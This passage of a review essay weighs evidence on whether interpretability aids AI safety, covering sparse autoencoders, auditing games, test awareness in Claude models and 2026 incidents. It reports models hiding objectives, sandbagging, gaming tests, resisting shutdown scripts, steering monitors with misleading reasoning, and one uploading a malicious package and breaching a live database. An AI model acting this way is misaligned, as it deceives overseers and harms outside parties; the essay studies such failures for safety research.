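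This is good evidence that *AxBench* understated what SAEs can do, though the two tests measured different things. Wu and colleagues tried to steer towards concepts drawn from a list, whether or not the SAE had a good feature for them. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 feature-label pairs that passed their filters for each site. Their concepts also appear to have been simpler, since prompting also worked better on them. An SAE may have no suitable feature for the particular concept someone needs. This is likely to happen often if SAEs mostly learn common features, as they did in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

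Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train language models to follow instructions. That doesn't matter to a user who only wants a certain behaviour. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products. The comparison would be different for tasks where giving an instruction defeats its purpose, such as stopping a model from suspecting that it is being tested, but *AxBench* did not include any.

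### Known and unknown concepts

In every task that SAEs lost, the researchers knew beforehand which concept they wanted to detect or produce. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are much better suited to finding a concept that nobody has specified. For example, a newspaper may want to know which qualities of a headline attract readers. The answer could be something as familiar as surprise, but the newspaper can't train a probe for surprise until it suspects that surprise matters. An SAE provides a long list of candidates, and the newspaper can check which of them correlate with more clicks.

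This distinction fits the evidence quite well. DeepMind's SAEs were worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful intent, but they led researchers to notice question marks, which nobody had thought to look for. Peng and colleagues also explain that SAEs should do worse when the concept is known, because a probe on the original activations has more information than one on the SAE's imperfect copy.

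But language models can also make discoveries of this kind, by reading many texts and suggesting what distinguishes them. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with SAEs at finding unexpected differences between two versions of a chatbot. The researchers gave both versions the same 1,000 prompts from real users. In the simple method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers grouped similar ones together. In the SAE method, a separate model read all the answers, and the researchers looked for SAE features that were active more often on one version's answers. They then checked the proposed differences from both methods on 500 new prompts.

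Across three pairs of models, the two methods' findings were about equally accurate and equally interesting. Both detected that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice had become harmful, but only the simple method detected that its answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began to use more tables, the simple method described them as a way to organise information, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw a table's lines. However, the SAE method was more explicit about an increase in mathematical notation.

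SAEs thus do better at discovery than at detection, but in this comparison they only matched the baseline. The SAE method also didn't use the internals of the models being compared, since it analysed their answers using another model's activations. Both methods missed that one model had been fine-tuned to assume its user was a woman, which hardly ever showed in its answers. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed this.

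Marks thinks the distinction leaves out the most valuable use of interpretability. He estimates that discovering unexpected problems accounts for only about 35% of its expected value. He attributes most of the rest to cases where people know what they want a model to ignore but have no data that isolates it. Suppose a model learns to recognise professions from biographies, and every nurse in the data is a woman and every professor a man. More training on the same data can't teach the model to ignore gender, because the labels don't separate it from profession. But researchers who can identify the model's gender features can switch them off by hand.

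Marks and colleagues demonstrated this with SAE features. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, so he is less confident that the method will work on harder ones, but he still thinks the argument is sound. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common, since people who have the resources to do interpretability can usually collect better data instead.

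### Auditing games

Audits are closer than any of these tests to what safety researchers want from interpretability. In the best-known auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded answers, and trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

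The game showed that auditors can uncover a hidden objective, but it is weak evidence about the value of examining a model's internals. Only one of the four teams failed, so any feature unique to one team had a one-in-four chance of coinciding with the failure by luck. Marks has since reported that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was a good baseline in the game. He concluded that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than his team had realised, and that interpretability is therefore less needed.

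Auditors lost a harder game, in which they had to detect sandbagging. A model sandbags when it hides what it can do, for instance so that testers underestimate how dangerous it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, which was run by the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and another team had to identify those two. The auditors spent 160 person-hours working with prompts, transcripts and linear probes for deception, and classified one model correctly. Labelling all five as not sandbagging would have given them three correct answers, though it would have missed both sandbaggers.

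The auditors relied too much on black-box evidence, which made benign models look suspicious. The probes were more promising and correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tasks. But they also raised false alarms, and the auditors could not tell which results to trust, so access to the models' internals did not lead them to correct verdicts.

In a second phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so the auditors classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues still found it the most effective of the auditors' methods. Fine-tuning requires more than chat access, but it doesn't require understanding the model. After the game, the researchers tried SAEs and other probes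 and found them promising, though by then they knew which models were sandbagging. Only one team did the auditing, so its judgement may have affected the outcome as much as its tools did.

Games with human auditors are hard to repeat, so researchers increasingly use language models as auditors. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. The secret was a word, a coded instruction or the user's gender. A smaller model then tried to guess it using different tools. Black-box techniques, in which the trained model continues a partly written conversation, did best in all three settings. SAEs also helped consistently, but less, as did the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from an earlier layer.

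The gender setting resembles the one in which Kempf and colleagues' methods found nothing. Cywiński and colleagues show examples in which the model denied knowing the user's gender while its activations strongly indicated that the user was a woman. But they picked these examples for clarity, and the auditor already knew that the secret was a gender, so it had only two answers to choose from.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

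*AuditBench* is the broadest of these tests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, arguing against AI regulation or favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it. They then used either a milder or a more thorough kind of training to stop the models from confessing, which produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

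A small commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each of them 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. An auditor might name a common fault like flattery by luck, so the differences between tools are more informative than the success rates.

| Tools | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
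| Chat and simple black-box tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated completion of partly written answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the automated versions, a second model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and gave the investigator the results. This made a large difference because the investigator rarely used the simple tools well. The investigator did not use text completion at all in two-thirds of the audits that offered it.

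The five white-box tools had mixed results. On document-trained models that had the milder training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models that had the same milder training. On models that had the more thorough training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points for the document-trained models and 3.8 points for the conversation-trained models. Each of these four groups has 14 models, so the average effect over all 56 was close to zero.

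That average slightly understates how much the better tools helped. Steering towards honesty lowered performance by 13 points, because it made models admit to faults they did not have and the investigator then followed false leads. The other four tools must have added about three points on average. SAEs and the logit lens helped little. The most useful were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and a steering vector derived from confessions.

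The investigator discovered that one model opposed AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits when it could only chat with the model. It succeeded in 8 with an SAE, which pointed to features about governance and criticism of government, in 14 with an activation oracle, and in 15 with either of two black-box tools. Another model praised the work of Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the investigator find this. When an automated tool had the model write users' messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits.

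Sometimes the investigator failed to use the evidence it had. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code just to pass the tests. The SAE found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking ordinary questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might get more from the same features, so the results reflect both the tool and its user, as they do in experiments with human users. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that they planted the behaviours by narrow fine-tuning, which may leave unusually clear traces in the activations. They cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues in which an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training far better than one limited to prompting. If ordinary training leaves fainter traces, white-box tools may do worse on real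 models than on planted ones.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) suggests why black-box auditors do so well. (A model organism is a model in which researchers have deliberately produced a fault to study.) The researchers planted biases in models that answer clinical questions and measured how often each model's written reasoning openly used its bias. The more often it did, the more successful black-box audits tended to be, with a correlation of 0.79.

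Black-box audits may therefore become less effective as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. White-box tools will not necessarily work better, since in *AuditBench* they helped least with the models trained most thoroughly in concealment. In their survey, Barez and colleagues similarly say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly, where safety researchers most need an alternative.

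## What has interpretability contributed to the safety of released models?

The sixth claim is that interpretability does not lower the chance that AI systems cause serious harm. A good counterexample would be a safeguard on a real model, or a decision about one, that would have been worse without evidence from the model's internals. Unlike the designers of an auditing game, a company deciding whether to release a model does not know what is wrong with it, and the worst fault may be one that nobody has thought to look for. AI companies have published some results from several safety assessments that used interpretability, so people can look for a counterexample there.

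### Why critics expected little

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie's 2023 post, argues that whatever people want to do for safety with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. Segerie thought this was especially true of catching deceptive models, which behave well only while being watched. Segerie expected that if DeepMind ever announced it had discovered deception in a language model, ordinary prompting would have revealed it.

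Segerie was particularly dismissive of enumerative safety, the plan to list every feature in a model and check the list for dangerous ones. If a feature responds to guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may simply be able to recognise a gun. Segerie compares features to atoms, which are a poor guide to whether the molecules they form are dangerous. An ability such as hacking depends on many individually harmless features, so even a perfect SAE would not solve this problem.

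Segerie also quotes Hubinger's point that a model that would seize power given the opportunity may not be planning to do so now, just as a factory-cleaning robot may have no plan for what to do in a jungle. Its activations would then contain no such plan to find until the opportunity arose. But a behavioural test that never created the opportunity would miss the problem too.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that it is a mistake to demand a clear route from new science to its benefits, because nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Segerie objected that this argument would support almost any line of research. Hubinger thought catching deception would be even harder without interpretability, and expected good safety tests to need interpretability. In a later review of the post, Segerie conceded that some of its claims were now incorrect,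 mainly because of progress with SAEs and representation engineering, but still defended its view of what the field should prioritize.

Nanda's criticism is milder. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a personal opinion he published in May 2025, answers an argument he used to accept, that safety has to rest on interpretability because a clever deceptive model can fake good behaviour much more easily than its internal processes. Nanda replies that interpretability has equally deep problems, such as superposition and the errors of its tools, and that even researchers who understood 90% of a model could not rule out deception in the other 10%. He suggests that a highly reliable safeguard might have a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts that current research will produce one for superintelligent systems by any method.

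Nanda still wants interpretability among the safeguards, because it may catch cases that the others miss. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning catches 80% of sabotage attempts, and a probe catches 50%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, so adding the probe raises the detection rate from 80% to 90%. If the probe catches only attempts that the monitor also catches, it adds nothing. Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that finding deceptive AI even "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful.

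### Faults in plain view

Potts proposed the case of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic in 2025, as a test of whether interpretability helps with safety. OpenAI detected the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible or got a warning from the model's internals. Potts wrote that if interpretability had played a meaningful role, it would have convinced him of its value for safety.

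This test was fair in that the fault was real and the product was widely used. But it was also easy for behavioural methods, since anyone who reads a model's answers can notice extreme flattery. Potts himself said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on huge amounts of adversarial testing for now, while investing in interpretability for when those tests began to fail.

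Nanda's team at DeepMind had a similar experience with a more alarming fault. Models working through ten maths problems sometimes interfered with a script that was about to shut them down, even when the researchers had asked them to allow it, in what looked like self-preservation. A member of the team read the models' reasoning and found that they were trying to finish the problems, or had guessed that the script was the real puzzle. When the researchers told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance disappeared, even when the models were to be deleted and replaced.

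The team had planned to start with the simplest method, and that method was enough. Nanda called this slightly embarrassing for the more elaborate techniques. Segerie's prediction was correct in both cases, but anyone could see the flattery in GPT-4o's replies, and the models' written output in the shutdown experiment included their reasons for resisting.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

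Behavioural tests are less useful when a model can tell it is being tested. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that it often recognised tests and told the testers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. It also did much better than earlier models on alignment tests, including honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give a model a reason and an opportunity to misbehave, for example by blackmailing someone whose emails it can read. The rate of misaligned behaviour is usually said to have fallen to 0%. This could mean that the model was better aligned, or only that it was better at spotting honeypots.

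Anthropic's interpretability researchers compared the model's activations at different stages of training. *Tim Hua's Shortform*, written from outside the company, reports that SAE features related to testing became more active on the tests as training went on, and that the model mentioned more often that it might be in a test. The researchers then suppressed some of these features while the model ran. They also tried steering vectors made from pairs of statements, one calling the scenario real and the other calling it fiction.

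Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. The new rate of misbehaviour is usually given as roughly 8%, but several other vectors produced no misbehaviour, so the figure depends on which vector the researchers used. It also doesn't estimate how often the released model misbehaves, because most conversations are not designed to elicit misbehaviour.

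Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the technical report released with the model, supports a more cautious summary than a jump from 0% to 8%. Anthropic concluded that suppressing the features broadly made unethical behaviour more likely, but the steered model still usually did better than Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and otherwise did about as well.

The card includes examples from automated audits, in which another model sets up a scenario. In one, Claude was training a content filter and had access to private user data marked "do not use". It normally refused to use the data. When the researchers suppressed a feature labelled "fake or suspicious content", Claude wrote that it was violating the policy and used the data anyway, to get a better score. In another, Claude managed a mine that was poisoning the water of nearby villages. It normally called the scenario a test and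 declined to take part. With the feature suppressed, it kept production up while a clinic reported 47 poisoned patients.

### Did the steering cause the bad behaviour?

These examples have at least three possible explanations. The model may have behaved well because it recognised the test, in which case steering showed how it would have behaved if it hadn't. Steering may have damaged the model's judgement, as strong steering in many other directions might. Or the feature may do more than its label describes. For example, a feature for suspicious content could be part of a general wariness about wrongdoing, and a model without that wariness might behave worse whether or not it thought the scenario was real.

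Steering with random directions of the same strength is the natural control for damage, but it can't rule out the third explanation, because a random direction probably wouldn't affect the model's wariness. Observing the model without steering is more informative. If the features restrain the model in normal operation, it should misbehave more often when they happen to be weak.

Anthropic tested this by running the model ten times on each of 100 honeypots. It used an earlier version of the model, because the final one mentioned being tested so often that too few runs without such a mention remained. In runs where the model did not mention being tested, feature strength predicted misbehaviour weakly, but better than chance. The features therefore seem to have some influence on natural behaviour, and the effect was probably not just an artefact of steering. But Anthropic attributes only a small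 part of the variation between runs to them, too little to treat 8% as the model's true rate of misbehaviour without test awareness.

Even if recognising a test does make the model behave better, the model may not be scheming. Anthropic points out that the test could remind it of its ethical principles.

Outside commentators disagreed about how much of the improvement came from the model recognising tests. TheZvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argued that this was not the main cause, because the model also improved in situations where it could not have known it was being tested. A reader objected in the comments that this was weak evidence, since a scheming model would usually do best to misbehave only very rarely.

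This case meets Potts's challenge at least in part. Anthropic already knew from the model's own remarks that it recognised tests, but interpretability gave the company a way to estimate how much this mattered. The steered model was no worse than its predecessors, a finding that was relevant to the release decision and that the original test scores could not have provided. However, nothing suggests that the analysis changed the decision or prevented any harm.

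There are also simpler ways to get around test awareness. One, which Nanda lists, is to edit a model's written reasoning so that it appears to have concluded that it is not in a test. Another is to build more realistic tests, and Anthropic took its results as a strong reason to do so. Without a comparison on the same honeypots, we can't tell whether steering was better than either. Google DeepMind's interpretability team expects models to eventually recognise increasingly realistic tests, and values steering because it has different weaknesses.

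Steering did not restore confidence in the old tests. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the system card of Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to report full results for its scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model had often said it recognised these scenarios, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised them when it did not say so. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations.

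In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic recommended making white-box audits a standard part of testing before release. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview again included white-box analyses, in a part of the alignment assessment that hugobowne summarises in *Section 4b*. Anthropic evidently still considers them worth the effort. But to judge what they contribute, we would need to know how often they changed a conclusion Anthropic had drawn from the model's behaviour, which a count of pages or analyses can't show.

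### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In 2026 researchers had to explain serious misbehaviour outside a test environment. Anthropic regularly gives its models capture-the-flag exercises, in which they must break into a practice target and retrieve a secret. In four incidents, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

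Anthropic first reported three of the incidents on 30 July. It treated them mostly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described plans to check whether the models had known otherwise, partly by inspecting their internal states. In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment and withdrew part of its first explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

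Most of the evidence for this change came from black-box experiments. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that its commands had returned, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly drawn that conclusion after only 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, with added evidence that the system was real. This evidence raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without it. Only a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and that it had acted recklessly.

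Anthropic then used two white-box tools to look for doubts the model had not written down. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns activations into a paragraph of plain English. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. When Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the lens detected words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The model called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of them the NLA's paragraphs indicated that the environment was real.

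This could mean the model had doubts it did not express. But some of the NLA's paragraphs only described a "real" checkout page or a "real" wallet containing money, and things in a convincing simulation could fit those descriptions. It would help to know how often the NLA produces such paragraphs when a model correctly believes it is in a simulation.

The same tool suggested that the model was sometimes making excuses to continue, with a stable signal of this in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 told researchers that its actions were harmless. Anthropic offers an innocent explanation, that the model was writing an argument for continuing and the tool described that argument.

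A second model, an internal research model that broke into another company's system, allowed a useful comparison. Researchers asked it whether it would carry on if it knew that its target was real. In 210 answers it said no but then continued anyway, and the NLA detected excuses in ten of them. The NLA found no reliable sign of excuses in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, but the figures for this question suggest that there were only 15 such answers. If so, a tool that detected excuses equally often in both groups would still find none in those 15 about half the time, since (200/210)¹⁵ is about 0.48.

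Anthropic called the white-box results for Mythos 5 weakly suggestive and inconclusive on their own. It trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes NLAs more harshly, warning that they can hallucinate the thoughts researchers want to monitor and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a particular description. In Anthropic's investigation, interpretability supported a conclusion that other methods had largely established.

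It did not identify the cause of the biased reasoning either. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single root cause. A version of Mythos 5 with more varied alignment training showed less bias in its reasoning, averaging 2.8 instead of 4.1 on a ten-point scale where lower is better. As with GPT-4o, the most promising remedy was better training.

Anthropic's audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated, so white-box tools could not have examined the model's activations in that situation. This is close to the problem that Hubinger described, although Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 had goals beyond its task.

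Nearly all of these results come from the companies that built the models. Outside researchers can't repeat the steering experiments on Claude because they don't have the necessary access to its weights. Hua has instead trained models to behave differently under test and studied those. Companies also decide which analyses to publish, and they benefit from white-box results that make a model look safe. Anthropic published some weak or embarrassing results, and it signed an agreement giving the independent evaluator METR wide access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. But its first explanation of the incidents was more favourable to its models than its second, which is a good reason to want outside checks.

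### Probes as a first filter for misuse

Interpretability methods are used more routinely to detect misuse, such as a user asking for help with a cyberattack. Amodei had hoped that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically instead of finding them one by one. Probes are a more modest tool, but they take very little compute to run. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Nanda described himself as "a big convert to probes" and called them simple and boring but effective.

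Low cost matters because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 90% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct is

(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) = 0.9%.

In a million conversations, the probe flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. If a company banned every flagged user, it would ban about 111 innocent people for each guilty one.

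The probe is still useful as a first filter. The company can send the 10,089 flagged conversations to a slower and more expensive monitor, such as a language model that reads them in full. If this second monitor has the same error rates as the probe, and its errors are independent of the probe's, it flags 81 harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones, so 45% of its flags are correct. It reads only about 1% of the traffic. The probe misses ten harmful conversations and the second monitor misses nine more. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because the language model may also wrongly flag a chemistry lesson that the probe wrongly flagged.

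DeepMind's team recommends probes for this role and cites work by Cunningham and colleagues as evidence that probes are good at detecting misuse of leading models. Anthropic has also reported applying its misuse classifiers to transcripts of the 2026 incidents afterwards, because it had deliberately switched its safeguards off for the exercises. The classifiers would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic studied in depth within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. Probe scores for the models' actions alone would have flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript.

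This is good evidence that probes can detect hacking, but it does not show that they can detect misalignment, because in many of those turns the model was attacking the practice target, as it was supposed to. A single flagged turn is enough for Anthropic's classifiers to end a session, so they also need a very low false-alarm rate. If 0.1% of harmless turns trigger an alarm, independently of one another, a harmless session of 100 turns has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of ending early.

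Misuse probes are probably the most practical contribution of white-box methods to the safety of released models. Whether they also count as a success for interpretability depends on the issue Marks raised, since people learn nothing about how a model works from a probe that nobody examines. For a company that only wants a cheap filter, the relevant comparison is between a probe and a small classifier that reads the text.

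### When models write down less of their reasoning

Safety researchers currently rely heavily on monitoring a model's written reasoning. In 2025, Nanda considered this easier to benefit from than interpretability, but also very fragile. Written reasoning can leave out what determined an answer. In one study he worked on, models sometimes answered yes both when asked whether magnesium has a larger atomic number than aluminium and when asked the reverse. Their written reasoning used facts selected to suit each answer and never mentioned the influence of the question's order.

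Nanda thinks that a monitor can tolerate some omissions of this kind, as long as a model could not carry out something like sabotage without revealing it in writing. On tasks near the limit of its ability, a model probably has to write out intermediate steps, which a monitor can read. As a model gets better at working without writing, it can do more tasks without leaving a monitor anything to read. The trend that Lindsey described, with Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra as examples, therefore weakens this kind of monitoring.

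Training can make the problem worse if developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, because the model may learn to hide what it is really doing. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but it discovered in 2026 that it had accidentally trained on the written reasoning in a fraction of its runs. It froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month, partly to fix the cause.

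A model's misleading reasoning can also make a monitor miss harmful actions. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's statements about a simulation led it to judge that no harm was being done. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. With the internal research model, the monitor flagged actions only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused, and it flagged nothing once that text was removed. A company could run both versions of the monitor without looking inside the model.

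White-box monitoring becomes more valuable as the alternatives get worse, even if it does not improve. In the earlier example, the monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 80% of sabotage, and a probe that caught 50% added ten percentage points. If the reasoning becomes less readable and the first monitor catches only 40%, the two together catch 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%, so the same probe adds 30 points. This assumes that the probe still works as well as before, which the results of *AuditBench* give some reason to doubt.

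DeepMind's team thinks models will probably come to reason in lists of numbers instead of words, so people would no longer be able to monitor them by reading their reasoning. The team wants interpretability researchers to find ways to translate that reasoning into ordinary language. NLAs are designed to do something similar with activations, and the Mythos 5 investigation showed how uncertain such translations still are.

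### Work that a model does badly on purpose

Reading what a model writes would also be of little use if the model deliberately did poor work and wrote nothing about why. Google DeepMind's team worries that a scheming model might sandbag on crucial work such as AI safety research. The team thinks methods that use a model's internals may work well against this. However, access to internals did not lead the auditors in Taylor and colleagues' game to correct verdicts.

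Suppose a company gives a model two sets of programming tasks that differ only in their stated purpose, and the model completes fewer of those described as safety research. The company would have discovered the gap from behaviour alone, as Segerie would expect. But it still wouldn't know whether the model was sandbagging or had misunderstood the safety tasks.

Researchers could look for features that are more active in the safety version and test whether suppressing them closes the gap. They would also need to test whether a clearer prompt closes it just as well, because changing the prompt was enough to explain why DeepMind's models resisted being shut down.

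## What evidence would settle the dispute?

A sceptic and a defender can read the same auditing results and both feel vindicated, because neither said beforehand which result would change their mind. ImageNet changed opinion about neural networks partly because the critics had accepted the test before they saw the results. Each of the six claims can be tested this way.

| Claim | Experiment | The sceptic is right if | The sceptic is wrong if | How the test could mislead |
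|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations are false | Explain randomly chosen behaviours, then predict the results of interventions nobody has tried | The predictions are no better than those of a rival explanation | They are clearly better | The rivals may predict the same results |
| Large networks cannot be understood | Explain randomly chosen behaviours in ever larger networks, with a limit on pages and hours | Accuracy on rare cases falls steadily as the networks grow | Short explanations stay accurate, even on rare cases | Failure may be due to today's tools |
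| Explanations do not help users | Randomly give users either an answer with a confidence score or the same plus an explanation | Users catch no more of the model's errors | They reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones | Deferring to a good model raises accuracy without better judgement |
| No better models or new knowledge | Give development teams the same flawed model and budget, and give half of them an analysis of its internals | Both groups improve the model equally | The teams with the analysis gain more, and the gain lasts at larger scale | Every team may already use ideas that came from interpretability |
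| Simpler methods do as well | Let outsiders choose the tasks and specialists tune each method on an equal budget | The baseline matches or wins on every task | An interpretability method wins on a kind of task named in advance | The baseline may be weak |
| Safety does not benefit | Randomly give auditors access to a model's internals or only to its inputs and outputs | Both groups find the same share of serious flaws | Auditors with internals find more, without more false alarms | Planted flaws may be easier to see inside a model than natural ones |

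The claim about simpler methods covers everything that interpretability methods achieve, so one sound counterexample is enough to refute it. The claim about large networks is the hardest to settle because it concerns what is possible. No number of failed attempts can prove it, although a steady loss of accuracy in larger networks would make it more likely.

A successful explanation of a network would also be provisional. Barez and colleagues describe three attempts to explain how small networks learn group operations, which are rules for combining things, such as adding hours on a clock. One team published an explanation in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team found both incomplete and offered a broader account that covers them.

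The trial with development teams would measure what further analysis adds, but not the value of past discoveries such as registers, which every team could already use. Orgad and colleagues suggest judging individual papers by how precisely they specify an action and how well anyone has tested whether that action helps. Their example of work that does well on both is representation fine-tuning, which adapts a model by adjusting its activations. It drew on interpretability findings, and its inventors tested it as an alternative to LoRA.

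Companies could run a less demanding safety test on the models they release. Before a release, the safety team would write down its verdict from behavioural evidence alone and leave a dated copy with an outside evaluator. The team would then read the white-box results and revise its verdict if necessary. After a few years, outsiders could count how often the white-box results had led to a changed verdict and how often later incidents showed that the change was right. Anthropic's system cards don't include these counts.

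### Casper's engineering standard

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, wants interpretability researchers to produce tools that help engineers. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023), he mentioned a collection of 5,199 interpretability papers and complained of a large gap between this research and its engineering applications. Casper accepted that exploratory work is necessary, but argued that AI safety is fundamentally an engineering problem, so the research should by then have produced more helpful tools.

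By this standard, an explanation must let someone predict how a model will respond to unfamiliar inputs, change its behaviour, or replace it with something simpler. It must do this at least as well as methods from outside interpretability.

A lack of useful tools may not count against the research. In the comments on Casper's post, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research distinguished a clear plan that still lacks a component from a rough feeling that this sort of work must help. A clear plan would not have worried him much, because it lets people see when the research has gone off track, but he thought the rough feeling was very common. Nanda gave Anthropic's work on superposition as an example of a missing component, since researchers needed it before they could study circuits in real language models.

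In May 2024 Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on SAEs, with a probability for each. *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a page on the prediction market Manifold, reproduces the list. Casper gave a 99% chance that the paper would include people judging features by eye, 95% that it would include experiments that amplify or suppress hand-picked features, and 80% that it would include a hand-picked demonstration of some useful kind of task. The other seven would have been more impressive, and he gave them probabilities from 5% to 25%, including 25% for finding and removing a harmful behaviour and 5% for fixing a fault that was absent from the SAE's training data.

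Only the first three happened. In *EIS XIII* (2024), Casper scored the paper by adding 1 − p for each prediction that came true and subtracting p for each that did not, where p is its probability:

(0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20) − (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = −0.74.

The score is weak evidence for Casper's conclusion that the paper fell short of expectations. The probabilities add up to 3.74 expected successes, and the paper had three. If the probabilities were accurate and the outcomes independent, there was about a one-in-three chance that all seven unlikely predictions would fail. The score is better evidence that Casper understood the research, because Casper expected demonstrations and doubted that Anthropic would show SAEs beating other methods.

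The market was on whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the ten within a year, on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. Its creator settled it as "no" in June 2025 after inviting objections. This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it sounds, because the answer would also have been "no" if researchers had achieved four of the seven harder results.

Casper also objected to how Anthropic chose its demonstrations. The researchers found features that looked interpretable and showed that changing them had the expected effect. Casper wanted them to start from a list of edits that someone else had drawn up, make those edits with SAEs, and compare the results with fine-tuning and other ways of changing a model. One reader replied that it was important to learn whether SAEs work on large models at all, and that independent researchers could not run that experiment.

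### Predictions registered in advance

Anyone could score Casper's list because it was public before the paper appeared. Preregistration makes this routine by having scientists publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before they run the experiment. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), this lets reviewers distinguish real predictions from explanations that researchers thought of after seeing the results. AI conferences and journals do not require preregistration. *Reproducibility* recommends that they do, but acknowledges that it can make projects longer and more stressful.

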